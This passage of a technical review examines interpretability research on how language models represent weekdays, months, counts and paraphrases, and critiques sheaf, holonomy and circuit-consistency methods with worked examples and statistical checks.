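They then tested whether position on the ring affects the model's predictions about time. They used prompts that should be completed with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and computed the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. Moving the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. On a continuous clock, half the distance between two adjacent days would equal twelve hours.

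The comparison direction was the difference between activations for late and early times, with the part along the ring removed. Steering by the same amount along this direction moved the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. An effect on time was therefore detectable with these prompts. The model represents time of day at the weekday token, but not by position on the ring.

The gaps might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days. When the days were two apart, the activations' average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their angle to the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth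 of a day. The activations thus formed two groups, and averaging over both would have given a point in the gap, where few activations lay.

The gaps in question are between neighbouring days, where this test is least clear because the groups were too close together to separate cleanly. The hour experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the gaps are not meaningful.

Finally, the researchers collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and plotted the activations at that last token. The days overlapped heavily. Activations for one day typically lay 0.65 of the ring's radius from their average, and the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. To separate the effect of the day from that of the context, the researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one.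 The typical distance from a day's average fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. Context had mostly shifted all seven days together rather than rotating them into the gaps between days on the ring.

The subtraction also affects whether the points have a hole. If the original scatter was roughly normal and equal in all directions, then without the subtraction more than 2,000 of the 32,799 excerpts used for this analysis would fall within half a radius of the centre. They would fill the hole, so a barcode of the points would show no long loop. After the subtraction, almost none would fall there. The hole in ordinary text is therefore in the differences between days within a fixed context.

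Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that drawing the curve between the days differently could change the results. They also studied only one concept, which may be especially likely to look discrete because it has just seven values.

### Adding months without going around the circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition instead of rotating around the weekday or month circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Rotation also seems well suited to this modular arithmetic, because adding three days could mean turning three sevenths of the way around the weekday circle.

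To locate this step, the researchers searched for small subspaces that carry the input month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, they could change the input month and the number of months separately at the last token of the prompt. Just after that block, they could change only the answer cleanly. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, although the circle for the input month was present at the month's own token throughout.

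Feucht and colleagues then identified the quantity computed at layer 18 by patching between different kinds of problem. When they transferred the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they transferred it from the August question into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or occasionally 114. Transfers from month questions into addition problems produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never a month.

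Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would occupy the same position on a circle of months. But patching their layer 18 activations into an addition problem produced different numbers. The activations must therefore distinguish 3 from 15, which a circle with twelve positions cannot do. For some questions that the model answered wrongly, patching still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The model made the mistake when it converted the sum to a month.

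The addition uses circles with the same periods, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whatever the concept. For example, 14 and 4 share a position on the circle with period 10 but have different positions on the circle with period 20. The researchers traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feedforward block. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%.

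This is compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues. Moving an activation from Monday to Thursday on the input circle makes the later layers start from a different day, so the answer changes whichever method of addition they use. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the circle for the answer at layer 28, after the model had finished the addition. In Llama, then, circles represent the input day or month and the answer, but the model does not calculate the answer by rotating along them. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition, so other models may work differently.

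### Why text produces circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months from how often words occur together, which would explain why a model has the circle even if it does not need it to add months. In English text, how often two months occur together, relative to their individual frequencies, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

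For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with each adjacent season and 0 with the opposite one, and we want vectors whose dot products equal these scores. Subtracting the average vector lowers every dot product by 1, giving 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products. They form the corners of a square in seasonal order, although we specified only the scores and not a circular arrangement.

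The general formula works the same way. For m evenly spaced words with score C(k) at a separation of k steps, the strength of a pattern that repeats n times around the cycle is

λ_n = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πn/m) + … + C(m−1) cos(2πn(m−1)/m).

Word i then has a pair of coordinates proportional to √λ_n cos(2πni/m) and √λ_n sin(2πni/m) for each n. When the scores decline smoothly with separation, λ_1 is usually the largest, so the first two dimensions show a circle. The coordinates with larger n bend this circle into further dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) shows that Mistral's representations of weekdays and months have such bends, which are not visible in a two-dimensional plot.

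The circle does not depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from the table of co-occurrences in Wikipedia and recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding May, which is also a common verb, still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than others, so they supply the missing seasonal information. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

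Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion with a small network that compresses lists of the words present in a passage. They found a circle by applying principal component analysis to the twelve columns of data for the months, without any network. The network learned the same arrangement when it had to compress 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. With more dimensions, the vectors for the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so their Vietoris-Rips complex has no loop at any scale.

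Prieto and colleagues distinguish circles that are a by-product of correlated data and limited space from circles that a network learns because its task requires the sine and cosine of an angle, as in modular addition. In the modular addition data, every pair of numbers occurs only once, so correlations cannot produce the circle. Removing the directions for sine and cosine from the trained networks reduced accuracy from 100% to 3%.

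*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalizes the argument to other symmetries. The circle of months follows from symmetry under shifts around a cycle of twelve, and the same theory gives a sphere for language models' representations of celestial objects.

None of these derivations needs a representation of the time between two months, because scores between the names alone are enough to produce the circle, just as they produced the square of seasons. A theory by Modell and colleagues also leaves open whether the representation is continuous. They assume that the values of a concept and their representations correspond one to one and continuously, and prove that the two then have the same topology. A concept that is a continuous cycle is therefore represented by a loop, and a concept with seven values by seven points.

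### Quantities with values in between

Some quantities clearly have intermediate values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are already in the current line. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

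Two interventions connect this curve to the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's six-dimensional subspace, which substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the average activation for the current character count with the average for other counts. Making this replacement within the subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

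Character counts are whole numbers, and the researchers substituted average activations from counts that occur, not points interpolated between them. But neighbouring counts overlap so much that there are hardly any gaps to test. Probes that estimate the count from an activation have a typical error of 5 characters, five times the spacing between neighbouring counts. For weekdays, the scatter within a day is only about a quarter of the spacing between days once the effect of context is removed. The character-count results are evidence that the model uses a continuous representation, but the curve of counts has two ends and therefore no hole.

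Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied another continuous case, in which Llama-3.2 is given samples from a normal distribution and must infer its parameters. The inferred parameters lie on curved surfaces in activation space. Linear steering moved activations off these surfaces and caused unintended changes in several properties at once, while methods that followed the surfaces' geometry kept the model within the intended family of beliefs. In this case, a point between two observed values has a clear meaning, because a mean of 4.5 is as valid as 4 or 5.

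Activations can form a loop even when the continuous quantity they represent does not wrap around. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, where position runs from a wall on one side to a goal on the other. The activations for position formed a closed curve because the network gave similar activations to the two ends. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering along a straight line between the same activations produced blurred or ambiguous cars. This supports a continuous representation of position, but the hole in the curve does not reflect the structure of position itself.

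Colours and calendar dates would be better tests of a continuous loop than the seven days of the week, because hue varies continuously and a year has 365 dates. Modell and colleagues found both arranged around loops in an OpenAI text-embedding model. Gupta and colleagues propose colour as a next case for their methods. Steering between red and orange should produce an intermediate shade if the loop is continuous, and a sudden switch if the model has only a separate state for each colour name.

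## Sheaves built on paraphrases and circuits of trained language models

Rewording a sentence changes a language model's activations even when the meaning stays the same. Grant and Wang use a sheaf to separate the directions in which activations change under rewording from those in which they hardly change. They tested the method on nine models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters and report several null results for the parts of it that involve loops.

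### The paraphrase sheaf

The basic version of the paraphrase graph links 200 pairs of news sentences, so it has 400 nodes and 200 edges. Each node carries its sentence's mean activation over its tokens at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Every restriction map is the same projection Pᵀ, which keeps the 128 directions of greatest variance.

The disagreement on edge i is PᵀΔᵢ, where Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in the pair. Grant and Wang average the products of these disagreements over all N pairs:

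L = (1/N) Σ (PᵀΔᵢ)(PᵀΔᵢ)ᵀ = Pᵀ C P, where C = (1/N) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

The second equality, their Proposition 3.1, holds because P is the same for every sentence and can be taken out of the sum. C is the covariance of the within-pair differences, computed without subtracting their mean, so the sheaf construction amounts to projecting this covariance and finding its eigenvectors.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, P is the identity, and three pairs have the differences (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Then C has 8/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first coordinate varies most under rewording and the second varies least, and calculating this doesn't require a graph.

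Grant and Wang use "H0" for the 20 eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and "H1 directions" for those with the largest. These are not the sheaf's actual cohomology groups. H1 is zero on this graph, as Grant and Wang point out, and the dimension of the actual H0 does not depend on the activations here. We will call the 20 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues the stable directions and the 20 with the largest the variable directions.

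### Retrieving facts from the stable directions

If the stable directions preserve meaning, they should help identify a reworded fact. Grant and Wang took 500 facts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements with several wordings each. They found the stable directions using 350 facts and tested them on the other 150. For each test prompt, they compared facts of the same type, such as capitals of countries, and picked the one with the nearest average activation.

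| Space used for the comparison | Dimensions | Average accuracy over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable directions | 20 | 81.6% |
| Full activations | 768 to 4,096 | 64.5% |
| Full activations after LEACE | one fewer | 64.5% |
| Random directions | 20 | 51.2% |
| Leading principal components after LEACE | 20 | 33.6% |
| Leading principal components | 20 | 30.5% |

The paper's headline result is an average advantage of 17.1 percentage points over LEACE. The method in *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change to activations that removes all linear information about a chosen concept. Grant and Wang used it to remove the distinction between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains. Accuracy with LEACE matched accuracy with the full activations to the nearest tenth of a point in all eight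 models. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over unmodified activations but provides little evidence about LEACE, which was designed for a different purpose.

The comparison with random directions is more informative. The stable directions are better in every model, by 30 points on average. The leading principal components do worse than random directions, presumably because much of the variance in activations comes from wording. Discarding that variation clearly helps with this task.

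Methods that use fact labels do slightly better. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions that separate labelled groups, averaged 83.7%. The stable directions did better than both LDA and a second labelled method in three models, but worse than the labelled methods in the other five.

The distinction between labelled and unlabelled methods is also less clear than it sounds. If we know that five prompts are paraphrases of one another, we know that they state the same fact. When the graph links all K paraphrases of a fact to one another, the sum over its edges is

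Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ)(hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ = K Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

where h̄ is the fact's average activation. The right-hand side is K times the fact's scatter around its own average, which LDA also uses. LDA then compares this with the scatter between facts, while the sheaf method ignores the scatter between facts. With such a graph, the stable directions averaged 87.3%, which is higher than LDA's 83.7%, although the two figures come from different runs.

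The projection matters little. Replacing it with a random projection gave 74.2%, and omitting it gave 77.5%. In the larger models, omitting it leaves the stable directions partly arbitrary. The 350 training facts have at most seven wordings each, so comparing each wording with the next gives at most 2,100 differences. Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions therefore include at least 1,996 independent directions along which paired wordings do not differ, and any 20 of these would qualify equally as the stable directions. The 20 the software returned still scored 83.3%.

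Two other results limit the claim that the stable directions contain a sentence's meaning. When Grant and Wang fitted the map on general collections of paraphrases instead of CounterFact, average accuracy fell to between 56% and 60%, only modestly above the accuracy of random directions, so the directions that work best are partly specific to one kind of prompt. When they searched among all 60 facts in a smaller set, rather than only facts of the same type, full activations did better than the stable directions in four of six models. Mistral-7B scored 100% with full activations and 80.7% with the stable directions.

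### Removing the variable directions

To test whether the variable directions affect the output, Grant and Wang first used individual activation coordinates as a simpler substitute for the directions. They zeroed the 20 or 64 coordinates that differed most between paraphrases. This changed later activations or output scores 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing the same number of control coordinates.

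Grant and Wang chose control coordinates whose individual variability was as close as possible to the average of the tested ones. But the tested coordinates are the most variable by construction, and the controls had only 0.13 to 0.53 of their total variability. If the effect were proportional to the variability removed, this difference alone would give ratios of tested to control effects of about 2 to 8. Grant and Wang acknowledge that this explains part of the effect. Their earlier workshop version described the controls as matched in total variance. It reported the same ratios for four models but only 3.45 for Mistral-7B. The later version reports 19.71 for that model, under a different protocol that reports the best of three depths.

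They also removed the variable directions themselves, which changed the model's next-token probabilities 18 to 398 times as much as removing random subspaces of the same dimension. In Mistral-7B, the share of prompts for which the model produced the correct fact fell from 46.7% to zero, compared with 47.0% after removing random directions. However, activations in Mistral-7B spread 6.6 times as widely along the variable directions as along these random ones, so the two removals again took out unequal amounts of activation.

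The loss of facts also seems inconsistent with the idea that the variable directions carry wording and the stable ones carry content, because removing the variable directions should then change how the model expresses a fact but leave the fact intact. The facts were probably lost because the model was no longer producing normal text. The workshop version reports that the share of repetitive text from Mistral-7B rose from 0.18 to 0.90 after the removal. The experiments show that these directions are important to the model, but a fairer test of whether paraphrases are needed to find them would remove the 20 leading principal components for comparison.

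### Adding real loops

Grant and Wang also added loops to the graph in several ways, which allows a test of whether cohomology contributes anything.

The simplest construction joins all the paraphrases of a fact in a ring. This improved retrieval by an average of 6.5 points compared with a graph of pairs. A control experiment tested whether the loop was responsible by comparing a ring of five paraphrases with an open path through six, which has the same number of edges but no loop. The path improved on pairs by 7.7 points. The ring was only 0.5 points better than the path, and the 95% confidence interval for this difference included zero in all eight models.

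There is a simple reason. If a and b agree, and b and c agree, then a and c must agree as well, so the edge that closes the loop adds no new condition. The gain comes from requiring agreement among more paraphrases at once. (The paper is unclear about the starting point, since it describes the pair graph in one place as a chain that already connects all of a fact's paraphrases. The comparison between the ring and the path does not depend on this.)

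A second graph joins five paraphrases of each of 60 facts in a ring, and adds a ring for each of six types of fact. It has 300 nodes, 360 edges and 6 separate pieces, so it has 360 − 300 + 6 = 66 loops whatever the activations are. To measure holonomy on this graph, Grant and Wang gave each node its own projection to eight dimensions, fitted the rotation that best aligns each node with its neighbour, and multiplied the rotations around each loop. They then measured the product's distance from the identity, which would be 0 for perfect consistency and about 4 for random rotations.

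| Model | Real paraphrases | Shuffled paraphrases | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.52 | 2.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.24 |

The shuffled version reassigns paraphrases at random among facts of the same type. None of the differences between the real and shuffled values is significant, so there is no evidence that the holonomy depends on which sentences state the same fact. The test is not very sensitive, because with 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The real values are slightly higher than the shuffled ones in all four models, and a larger experiment might detect a small effect.

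Much of the measured holonomy is also noise from fitting eight-dimensional rotations to at most six token activations per node. With two activations per node, the average distance in the four models was between 3.1 and 4.4, and with six it fell to between 2.2 and 2.8. It might fall further with more data.

Grant and Wang also tried to use the 66 loops for retrieval by projecting activations onto directions derived from the harmonic edge assignments. Accuracy on GPT-2 was 36.3%, compared with 49.1% for random directions.

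In the workshop version, Grant and Wang also built Vietoris-Rips complexes from GPT-2's activations on 20 sentences. They found a nonzero H1 in 8 of 25 combinations of layer and distance threshold. Its dimension was always 8 or 16 because the stalks were eight-dimensional and the maps were identical, so each loop counted eight times. At the three lowest thresholds, real activations had loops in 5 of 15 combinations, while random points, used as a null control, had them in 50% to 71% of trials.

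### What harmonic mass measures

The most ambitious use of loops is the grid of sentences and layers, with one square for each pair of paraphrases and each step between consecutive layers. Grant and Wang assign a vector to every edge and calculate the harmonic mass, which is the share of the total squared length that belongs to the harmonic part. For random edge vectors on two layers, the harmonic mass would average 0.25, because a quarter of the dimensions are harmonic.

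They interpret it as a test of whether moving to the next layer commutes with paraphrasing, that is, whether the order of the two steps matters. We can check this on a single square. Let x_a and x_b be the projected activations of the two paraphrases at the first layer, y_a and y_b those at the second, and R the rotation that best aligns the first layer with the second, all after subtracting the layer's mean. The four edges carry the vectors

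x_b − x_a, y_b − y_a, y_a − Rx_a, y_b − Rx_b.

Adding them up around the square, with the appropriate signs, gives

(x_b − x_a) + (y_b − Rx_b) − (y_b − y_a) − (y_a − Rx_a) = (x_b − x_a) − R(x_b − x_a).

All the second-layer activations cancel in the sum, leaving only how far the fitted R moves the difference between the paraphrases. If the next layer did something unexpected to one of the paraphrases, it would therefore affect the sum only through R. The harmonic part places a quarter of this sum on each edge of the square.

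This makes the harmonic mass depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose each activation has one coordinate, and the paraphrases sit at −0.5 and 0.5 in both layers. Then R = 1, and both the sum around the square and the harmonic mass are zero. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so principal component analysis could also reverse the axis at the second layer, which would put the paraphrases there at 0.5 and −0.5. The best alignment is then R = −1, and the sum around the square is 2. The harmonic part has a squared length of 1 out of a total of 2, so the harmonic mass is 0.5, although the model has not changed.

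Including the rotations in the restriction maps would remove this dependence. But each edge vector would then be the difference between two node vectors after the restriction maps are applied, and the harmonic mass would be zero for every model.

The measure may still reflect a real difference between models. Three models had low values and three had high ones, and this grouping persisted when Grant and Wang used 64 or 128 dimensions instead of 8, with up to eight layers. It also persisted when they filled in the squares with triangles, which removes the harmonic part, and measured the circulation around the triangles instead. A plausible explanation is that the main directions of variation keep their order and sign from layer to layer more in some models than in others. Comparing these directions between layers would test that explanation without a sheaf.

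### Harmonic mass and steering fragility

Grant and Wang use harmonic mass to predict how well a model tolerates steering. They added a random vector 0.3 times as long as a typical activation and counted how often the output still contained the correct fact. They call a model fragile if this happened rarely.

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | Harmonic mass, 16 layers | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
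| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 34.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.036 | not available | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.028 | 4.2% |

With two layers, the rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90, and a random ordering of the six models would give a correlation at least that high 1.4% of the time. Recomputing the correlation from the paper's values for deeper grids gives 0.77 with four or eight layers and 0.60 with 16. The 16-layer correlation covers only five models because GPT-2 has just 12 layers, and a random ordering of those five would give a correlation at least that high about 18% of the time. Excluding GPT-2 explains only part of the decline, since the other five models have a correlation of 0.82 with two layers.

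At 16 layers, Qwen has the largest harmonic mass of the five models despite being one of the robust ones. Llama-2-7B has a smaller value than Phi-2, although Llama-2-7B is far more fragile. If loops through the layers showed how a model propagates facts, we might expect including more layers to help distinguish fragile models from robust ones. The paper presents the two-layer result as its test of fragility and says that more models are needed before anyone uses it for prediction.

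The measure of fragility has a problem too, because it does not account for how many facts a model knew to begin with. In a separate test without steering, GPT-2 produced the correct fact for only 15.0% of prompts, compared with 46.7% for Mistral-7B and 47.3% for Llama-2-7B. The tests used different samples, but they suggest that steering cost GPT-2 about two fifths of its facts and Llama-2-7B about nine tenths. GPT-2's low score therefore largely reflects what it didn't know. (The workshop version reported 0% for GPT-2 at the same steering strength and left it out. With that value, the two-layer correlation would be 0.84.)

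The sheaf construction helped with steering in Llama-2-7B. A version that emphasizes differences between paraphrases preserved 31.0% of facts, compared with 13.7% for a standard steering vector and 4.2% for a random one. But the best restriction map varied between models, and another map preserved only 2.0% of facts in Llama-2-7B. In Mistral-7B, the best sheaf version preserved 41.6%, which was not significantly better than the 39.4% for a random vector. The experiments also counted any change in the output as a change of style, so they do not show which method produced the intended style.

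### Scoring circuits by inconsistency

Another proposal places a sheaf on a circuit, which is a set of model components, such as attention heads, that together perform a task. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, proposes a score for how coherently a circuit works on a given input. Krasnovsky hopes the score will be lower when a model makes something up.

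The nodes of the sheaf are the circuit's components. For an edge from u to v, the restriction map is the Jacobian J of v's activation with respect to u's. The inconsistency compares Ja_u, the prediction from u, with the actual activation a_v:

inconsistency = √(Σ|Ja_u − a_v|²) / √(Σ(|a_u|² + |a_v|²)).

Both sums run over all edges, and the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The final score is a measure of how much more information the whole circuit transmits than its parts, divided by 1 plus the inconsistency.

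Krasnovsky deliberately uses a disagreement energy rather than a class in H1, because an element of H1 has no natural size until one chooses how to measure it. A more basic reason is that disagreements computed from node activations always have a zero class in H1.

The energy can be positive even when a circuit works perfectly, if a component receives several inputs. Suppose components 1 and 2 output 1 and 2, and component 3 correctly adds them to get 3. The edge from component 1 predicts that component 3 will output 1, and the edge from component 2 predicts 2. The disagreements are −2 and −1, and the inconsistency is √(5/23), or about 0.47. Almost every component of a transformer combines several inputs like this.

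Nonlinearity and constant terms cause a similar error even with one input. If v = 3u − 1 and u = 2, multiplying u by the Jacobian gives 6, but v is 5. Bosca and Ghrist's sheaf avoids both problems by keeping all the inputs to a step in one node and including the constant terms, so a correct forward pass has no disagreement.

Krasnovsky tested the score only in a simulation with six nodes, each carrying 32 numbers, and left tests on language models for later. Two of the six nodes add up inputs from two others. We estimate from the variances in the published code that the inconsistency is about 0.4 before any noise is added. The inconsistency rose with noise, as intended, and the information term fell. But the noise on the nodes does not enter that term's calculation. The term fell because the code also makes the circuit's two branches less alike as the noise increases. The simulation therefore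 cannot show whether the score would detect a malfunctioning circuit, let alone a false answer.

The score also depends on which circuit the researcher selects. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that each work out with perfect accuracy which of two people in a sentence receives something. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they share only 96. A low score for one would not mean that the model was failing at the task, because the other might be working well. (Chen and colleagues also use the word "sheaf", but for a circuit that can perform a task with the rest of the model switched off. This is unrelated to the mathematical object.)

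### Sheaves and ordinary linear algebra

For a single layer with one shared projection, the sheaf is a way of describing a covariance matrix. It did suggest a useful experiment, changing the links between paraphrases to see whether retrieval improved. Someone starting from linear discriminant analysis (LDA) could have reached the same improvement by using the scatter within each fact.

The sheaf description would be more useful for activations that cannot simply be subtracted, such as those from models of different widths. Each node would then need its own restriction map, and the result would no longer reduce to a covariance of differences. Grant and Wang leave such comparisons for future work. Their only test with separate maps for each node was the holonomy measurement, which gave no significant difference from shuffled paraphrases.

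An informative class in H1 would need edge data that do not come from the node activations, such as the data from the fixed inputs and targets in Seely's networks. One could prompt a language model to compare pairs of sentences directly, for example by estimating how long one event preceded another, and check whether the answers sum to zero around a loop. If they did not, the model's answers would contradict each other, because no assignment of dates to the events could fit them all.

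## Measuring path dependence around loops

Suppose a vector is carried from one group of inputs to the next, around a loop and back to the first group. If it comes back changed, no single set of coordinates fits all the groups. This change is called holonomy. Grant and Wang found no significant difference in holonomy between real and shuffled paraphrases, but other researchers have based methods on it.

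### An arrow on a globe

An arrow starts at the north pole, pointing along the 0° meridian. Without turning it, we carry it down that meridian to the equator, a quarter of the way east around the equator, and back up to the pole. It arrives pointing along the 90° meridian, so the trip has rotated it by 90 degrees. On a sphere of radius 1, the angle of rotation in radians equals the area inside the route, here an eighth of the sphere's surface, or π/2. *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks* (2026) applies this rule to a chain of rewordings, which it treats as a path on a sphere.

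An arrow carried around a loop on a sphere can come back rotated, even though a sphere has no one-dimensional holes (b1 = 0), so holonomy is not evidence of such a hole. A lack of holonomy doesn't rule one out either, since a cylinder has a one-dimensional hole and an arrow carried around it comes back unchanged.

On a graph, linear maps carry the vector between neighbouring nodes. Suppose each node of a triangle has a plane as its stalk, and the maps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 rotate vectors by 30, 40 and 20 degrees. A vector from node 1 returns rotated by 90 degrees, so only the zero vector returns unchanged and H0 is 0, as with the change of sign in the Möbius sheaf. If the last map rotates by −70 degrees instead, every vector returns unchanged and H0 has dimension 2.

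The same reasoning works on any connected graph with invertible maps. The vector at one node determines all the others, and the result is consistent exactly when every loop through that node returns the vector unchanged. H0 is therefore the space of vectors that no loop changes. For maps that preserve length, *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2022) proves that H0 has the full dimension of a stalk if and only if all paths between any two nodes give the same map. H0 can also be smaller than a stalk without being zero. For example, if the stalks are three-dimensional and every loop rotates vectors around the same axis, only vectors along that axis stay unchanged, so H0 has dimension 1.

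The smallest eigenvalue of the sheaf Laplacian also depends on holonomy, but it varies with the length of the loop. For a ring of n nodes with two-dimensional stalks and a total rotation of θ (at most 180 degrees), the eigenvalue is 2 − 2 cos(θ/n). A rotation of 90 degrees gives 0.27 on a triangle and 0.017 on a ring of twelve nodes.

Once the triangle is filled in, the three maps can belong to a sheaf with invertible maps only if they have no holonomy. *Discrete Vector Bundles with Connection* (2021) identifies this flat case with a locally constant sheaf. Holonomy around a small loop that could be filled in measures curvature and is not a cohomology class.

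### An atlas of activation clusters

Interpretability research often assumes that one list of features can describe a layer for every kind of text. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, instead proposes an atlas of local descriptions and measures how badly they fit together. The main experiment used about 200,000 token activations from encyclopedia text, web pages and code, taken at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B. Javidnia grouped the activations into 128 clusters and linked each cluster to its nearest neighbours. Each cluster has its own 32 coordinate axes, which are the directions in which its activations vary most.

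For two linked clusters u and v, Javidnia compares two maps from u's coordinates to v's:

- Q comes from a regression on the activations near the border between the clusters, replaced by the closest rotation or reflection.
- P comes from the two sets of directions alone, again replaced by the closest rotation or reflection.

The shearing score is the size of Q − P, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The edge defect is g = PᵀQ, which is the identity if the two maps agree. Javidnia multiplies the defects around a loop to get a matrix H and reports

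D = ‖H − I‖ / √(2k),

where k = 32 and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. D² is the average of 1 − cos θ over the rotation angles of H. It follows that D is 0 for the identity, close to 1 for a random rotation, and √2 if H reverses every direction. (The paper gives the maximum as 1, but one of its own controls reaches 1.045.)

After Javidnia dropped links with too few border activations, the largest connected part of the graph had 90 clusters, 173 edges and therefore 84 independent loops. Their mean D was 0.554. Rotating every direction by 46 degrees would give this value, and reversing five of the 32 directions would give nearly the same value. The mean was 0.690 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 in Gemma 2 2B. Across six layers of Llama it ranged from 0.430 at layer 12 to 0.668 at layer 4.

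Some of the regressions are badly conditioned. They nearly collapse a direction, so small errors can change the fitted rotation a lot. Removing the worst-conditioned edges lowered the mean from 0.554 to 0.456 but left only 17 of the 84 loops. Javidnia suggests that poor conditioning inflates the apparent curvature. This is plausible, but the filter does not change the maps on the remaining edges, so the mean fell only because it was taken over a different set of loops.

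Shearing and holonomy come from the same edge defects, although Javidnia presents them as separate obstacles to a global description. If shearing is zero everywhere, so is holonomy. The mean shearing of 0.20 corresponds to a defect of about 0.28 on the scale of D. If the defects on successive edges were unrelated random rotations of that size, a loop of only four or five edges would have a D of about 0.55. The shared edge defects also explain why the two scores rise and fall together, with Qwen highest among the models and layer 12 lowest among the layers.

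### Checks that could not have failed

The atlas has a third score, jamming, for superposition within a cluster. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. The jamming score divides the number of features active on a typical token by the effective number of directions that affect the model's prediction. A theorem gives a minimum for the overlap. For example, three unit vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, and their squared dot products, summed over ordered pairs, come to at least 3²/2 − 3 = 1.5, which is the sum when the vectors are 120 degrees apart.

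The paper reports many successful checks, but several of them test statements that are true of any matrices:

| Check | Could it have failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of a spanning tree become the identity in suitable coordinates | No | Error of about 0.00002 |
| Each remaining edge then equals the holonomy of its loop | No | Agreement to about a millionth |
| The mismatch between Q and P on real activations exceeds a bound set by shearing | No | True on every edge |
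| Overlap between features exceeds the theoretical minimum | No | No violations |
| That minimum is above zero | Yes | 35 of 40 clusters in Llama, 38 in Qwen, 40 in Gemma |
| Clusters with more jamming have more overlap | Yes | Correlation of 0.63 in Llama, 0.03 in Qwen, −0.08 in Gemma |

Javidnia relies on the spanning-tree check to argue that the holonomy is not an artefact of coordinates. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. On the triangle with rotations of 30, 40 and 20 degrees, the edges 12 and 23 form such a tree. Turning the coordinates at node 2 by 30 degrees and those at node 3 by 70 reduces both edges to the identity, and the third edge then has the entire 90-degree rotation. This works for any rotations, and in the paper it works equally well when the cluster coordinates are random, so the check tests the arithmetic but provides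 no evidence about Llama.

The control with random coordinates is more useful. Javidnia kept the clusters and activations but replaced each cluster's 32 directions with random ones, and mean D rose to 1.002, the value for random rotations. This was expected, because two random sets of 32 directions in a 3,072-dimensional space barely overlap, so P is practically a random rotation whatever the activations are. The control shows that neighbouring clusters vary in related directions, but not how large D would be for data without curvature.

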